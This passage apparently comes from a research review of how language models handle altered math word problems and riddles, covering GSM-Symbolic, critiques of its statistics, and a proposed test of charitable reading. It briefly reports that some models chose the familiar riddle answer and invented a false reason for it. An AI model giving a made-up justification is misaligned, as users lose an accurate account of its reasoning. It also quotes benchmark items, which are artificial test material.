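OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 10.0 per cent of the altered problems on average. It used the old method in all of its errors on the first set, 68.4 per cent of those on the second and 75.7 per cent of those on the third. All these models are at least two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

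Ma and colleagues report that people used the original method less often than the models did. Human accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on the first set and rose on the other two, where the altered problems are simpler. Greater difficulty therefore can't explain the models' losses on those two sets. However, the human group was five researchers from the same laboratory. Each answered a fifth of the problems, so every problem had just one human answer. Ma and colleagues also asked the participants to write out their working, which would have discouraged quick guesses.

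### Irrelevant details in word problems

A much better-known study, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), suggests that models use whatever numbers a problem contains. The researchers made 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing the names and numbers, then added a detail that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. Because this detail doesn't reverse the goal, the results provide little evidence about reversion, but they do show how hard it is to write an altered question that everyone reads the same way.

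In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Without the detail (%) | With the detail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |
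| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. Some of the printed examples support this better than others. One shows a clear mistake by o1-preview, which was given the current prices of school supplies and had to work out how much Liam should pay now, assuming that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

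Another example is open to interpretation. A customer buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Since the question makes the donation a condition, it is reasonable to think the donation should affect the answer.

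### Removing the ambiguous details

An informal re-run in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to see how much of the loss came from such ambiguous questions. The original questions with distracting details weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details for 1,000 *GSM-Symbolic* problems, of which 945 were usable. On all 945, accuracy fell by close to the amount reported in 2024.

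GPT-5.5 then checked whether each detail was irrelevant. For example, it approved a bulk discount that didn't apply to the quantity in the question. It rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be worth two, because that could change his total. Only 117 of the 945 details passed. On the 117 problems with those details, the models scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower than without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

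This is good evidence that ambiguity can produce a large apparent failure. But a score of around 95 per cent on 117 questions can vary by about 4 points either way by chance, so the re-run could have missed a small real loss. GPT-5.5 may also have removed some fair questions. It rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, although last month's price doesn't affect what the item costs now. If GPT-5.5 shares other models' tendency to treat such details as relevant, its check would remove the questions that expose it.

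A second check, by Claude Opus, partly addresses this objection. Claude Opus kept about 36 per cent of the details, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the fall in accuracy was still small enough to be due to chance. But the two models often disagreed about which details were ambiguous, so it would be better to ask people. The more people who also subtract the small kiwis, the less fair the question is as a test of whether models can ignore a distraction.

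### New numbers can make a problem harder

The main part of *GSM-Symbolic* only changes names and numbers, so it should be as hard as the original problems. Most models did worse on it, but the differences were often small. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova et al., ICLR Blogposts, 2025) found that only 4 of the 25 models scored significantly differently on the new versions, and one of those improved. By contrast, all 25 did significantly worse when the problems included irrelevant details.

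Even the four significant changes are doubtful. Two of them are for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. On the new versions of the problems, each model's published score and margin of variation are identical to those of its instruction-trained counterpart. Their scores on the original problems differ, so the identical results look like copying errors.

The new numbers also tend to be larger. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that this change alone would lower Phi-3.5 mini's chance of getting all three calculations in the problem right from 86.6 to 82.1 per cent. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 open models on the main set and found significant changes for eight. Larger numbers accounted for half of these.

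Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that models such as Gemma 2 9B make very few arithmetic mistakes with numbers of this size. They accept that most of the drops in score aren't significant under the critics' statistical assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understood a problem would solve every version of it, so even random variation is a sign of weak reasoning. This standard is demanding, because anyone who understands a problem but occasionally slips would fail it.

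### Is the model being charitable?

A model that gives the familiar answer might be making a sensible guess about what the user meant. People misquote riddles, and few would ask how a cowboy who arrived on Sunday could leave on Monday after one night. A user who mentions that five kiwis were small might want them left out of the count, since there is no other obvious reason to mention their size.

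A simple calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose 10,000 people mean to ask a model the cowboy riddle, and 1 in 100 of them writes "Monday" by mistake. Another 10 people write "Monday" on purpose. The model receives the altered riddle 110 times, and in 100 of those cases (91 per cent) the user wanted the original. Answering that the horse's name is Sunday would satisfy most of these users. But the altered half of a benchmark contains only deliberate changes, so a model that answered this way would be wrong every time.

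Some results from the earlier tests support this explanation. Reasoning models sometimes dismissed a change as a typing error, and a warning that the text contained no mistakes raised average scores on altered puzzles.

Still, charitable reading can't explain all the failures. A reader who deliberately corrects a question would normally mention it, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when it set aside the faulty gauge reading. The models that still chose the lions' room invented a false reason, which a charitable reader wouldn't need to do. Nor does it make sense to treat every change as a slip, since someone might accidentally type "Monday" for "Sunday" but wouldn't accidentally describe rabbits as permanently infertile.

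*GSM-Symbolic* also provides evidence against the charitable explanation that models use irrelevant details because they assume the user meant them to count. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved problems, each with an irrelevant detail that the solution didn't use. The examples made it clear that such details didn't count, so a model trying to do what the user wanted should have ignored the next one. Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But these are small models from 2024, which may have been bad at learning from examples.

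*The Riddle Riddle* considers a related objection, that a model's expectation of a trick is statistically reasonable because text that looks like a riddle nearly always has one. The researchers reply that the models still fail to check whether the particular question needs a trick. This criticism is fair if a model never considers the literal answer, but less convincing if it does and decides that the user probably wanted the riddle. A one-sentence explanation gives little sign of which happened.

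### A test of charitable reading

Ivanova and colleagues suggest telling models that some of the information in a problem may be irrelevant. For altered riddles, researchers could tell the model whether the wording is intended. They would give it the same altered riddle twice, in separate conversations, with a different note each time:

- "I have checked this wording and it is exactly what I mean."
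- "I am writing this from memory and may have misquoted it."

Both notes draw attention to the wording, so closer reading alone shouldn't produce a large difference between the answers. The three likely explanations predict different results:

| Why the model gave the familiar answer | Answer after "checked" | Answer after "from memory" |
|---|---|---|
| It was reading the user charitably | Literal | Familiar |
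| The familiar solution took over (archetype override) | Familiar | Familiar |
| It overlooked the change but can notice it when prompted | Literal | Literal |

The effect of charity can then be measured as a difference:

charity effect = reversion rate after "from memory" − reversion rate after "checked"

If a model reverts to the familiar solution on 70 per cent of riddles after the "from memory" note but only 15 per cent after the "checked" note, that would strongly suggest it is reading the riddles charitably. If the rates are 70 and 65 per cent, the model is probably repeating the familiar solution regardless of what the user says. Real models will probably show a mixture, so the test should cover many riddles and repeat each one several times.

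As a control, the test would need to include the original riddles with the same two notes, because a model told that the wording is intended may read them too literally and miss a real trick. Each altered riddle should also have one clear literal answer and appear a second time in an unfamiliar setting.

People could also rate how likely each change is to be a slip, without seeing the models' answers. They would probably rate "Monday" in place of "Sunday" as a likely slip and a whole added sentence as an unlikely one. If models give the original answer because they treat the change as a slip, they should do so more often on changes rated as likely slips, even without a note. People who had recently learned the original riddles could take the same test to show how often human readers who know the familiar answer give it anyway.
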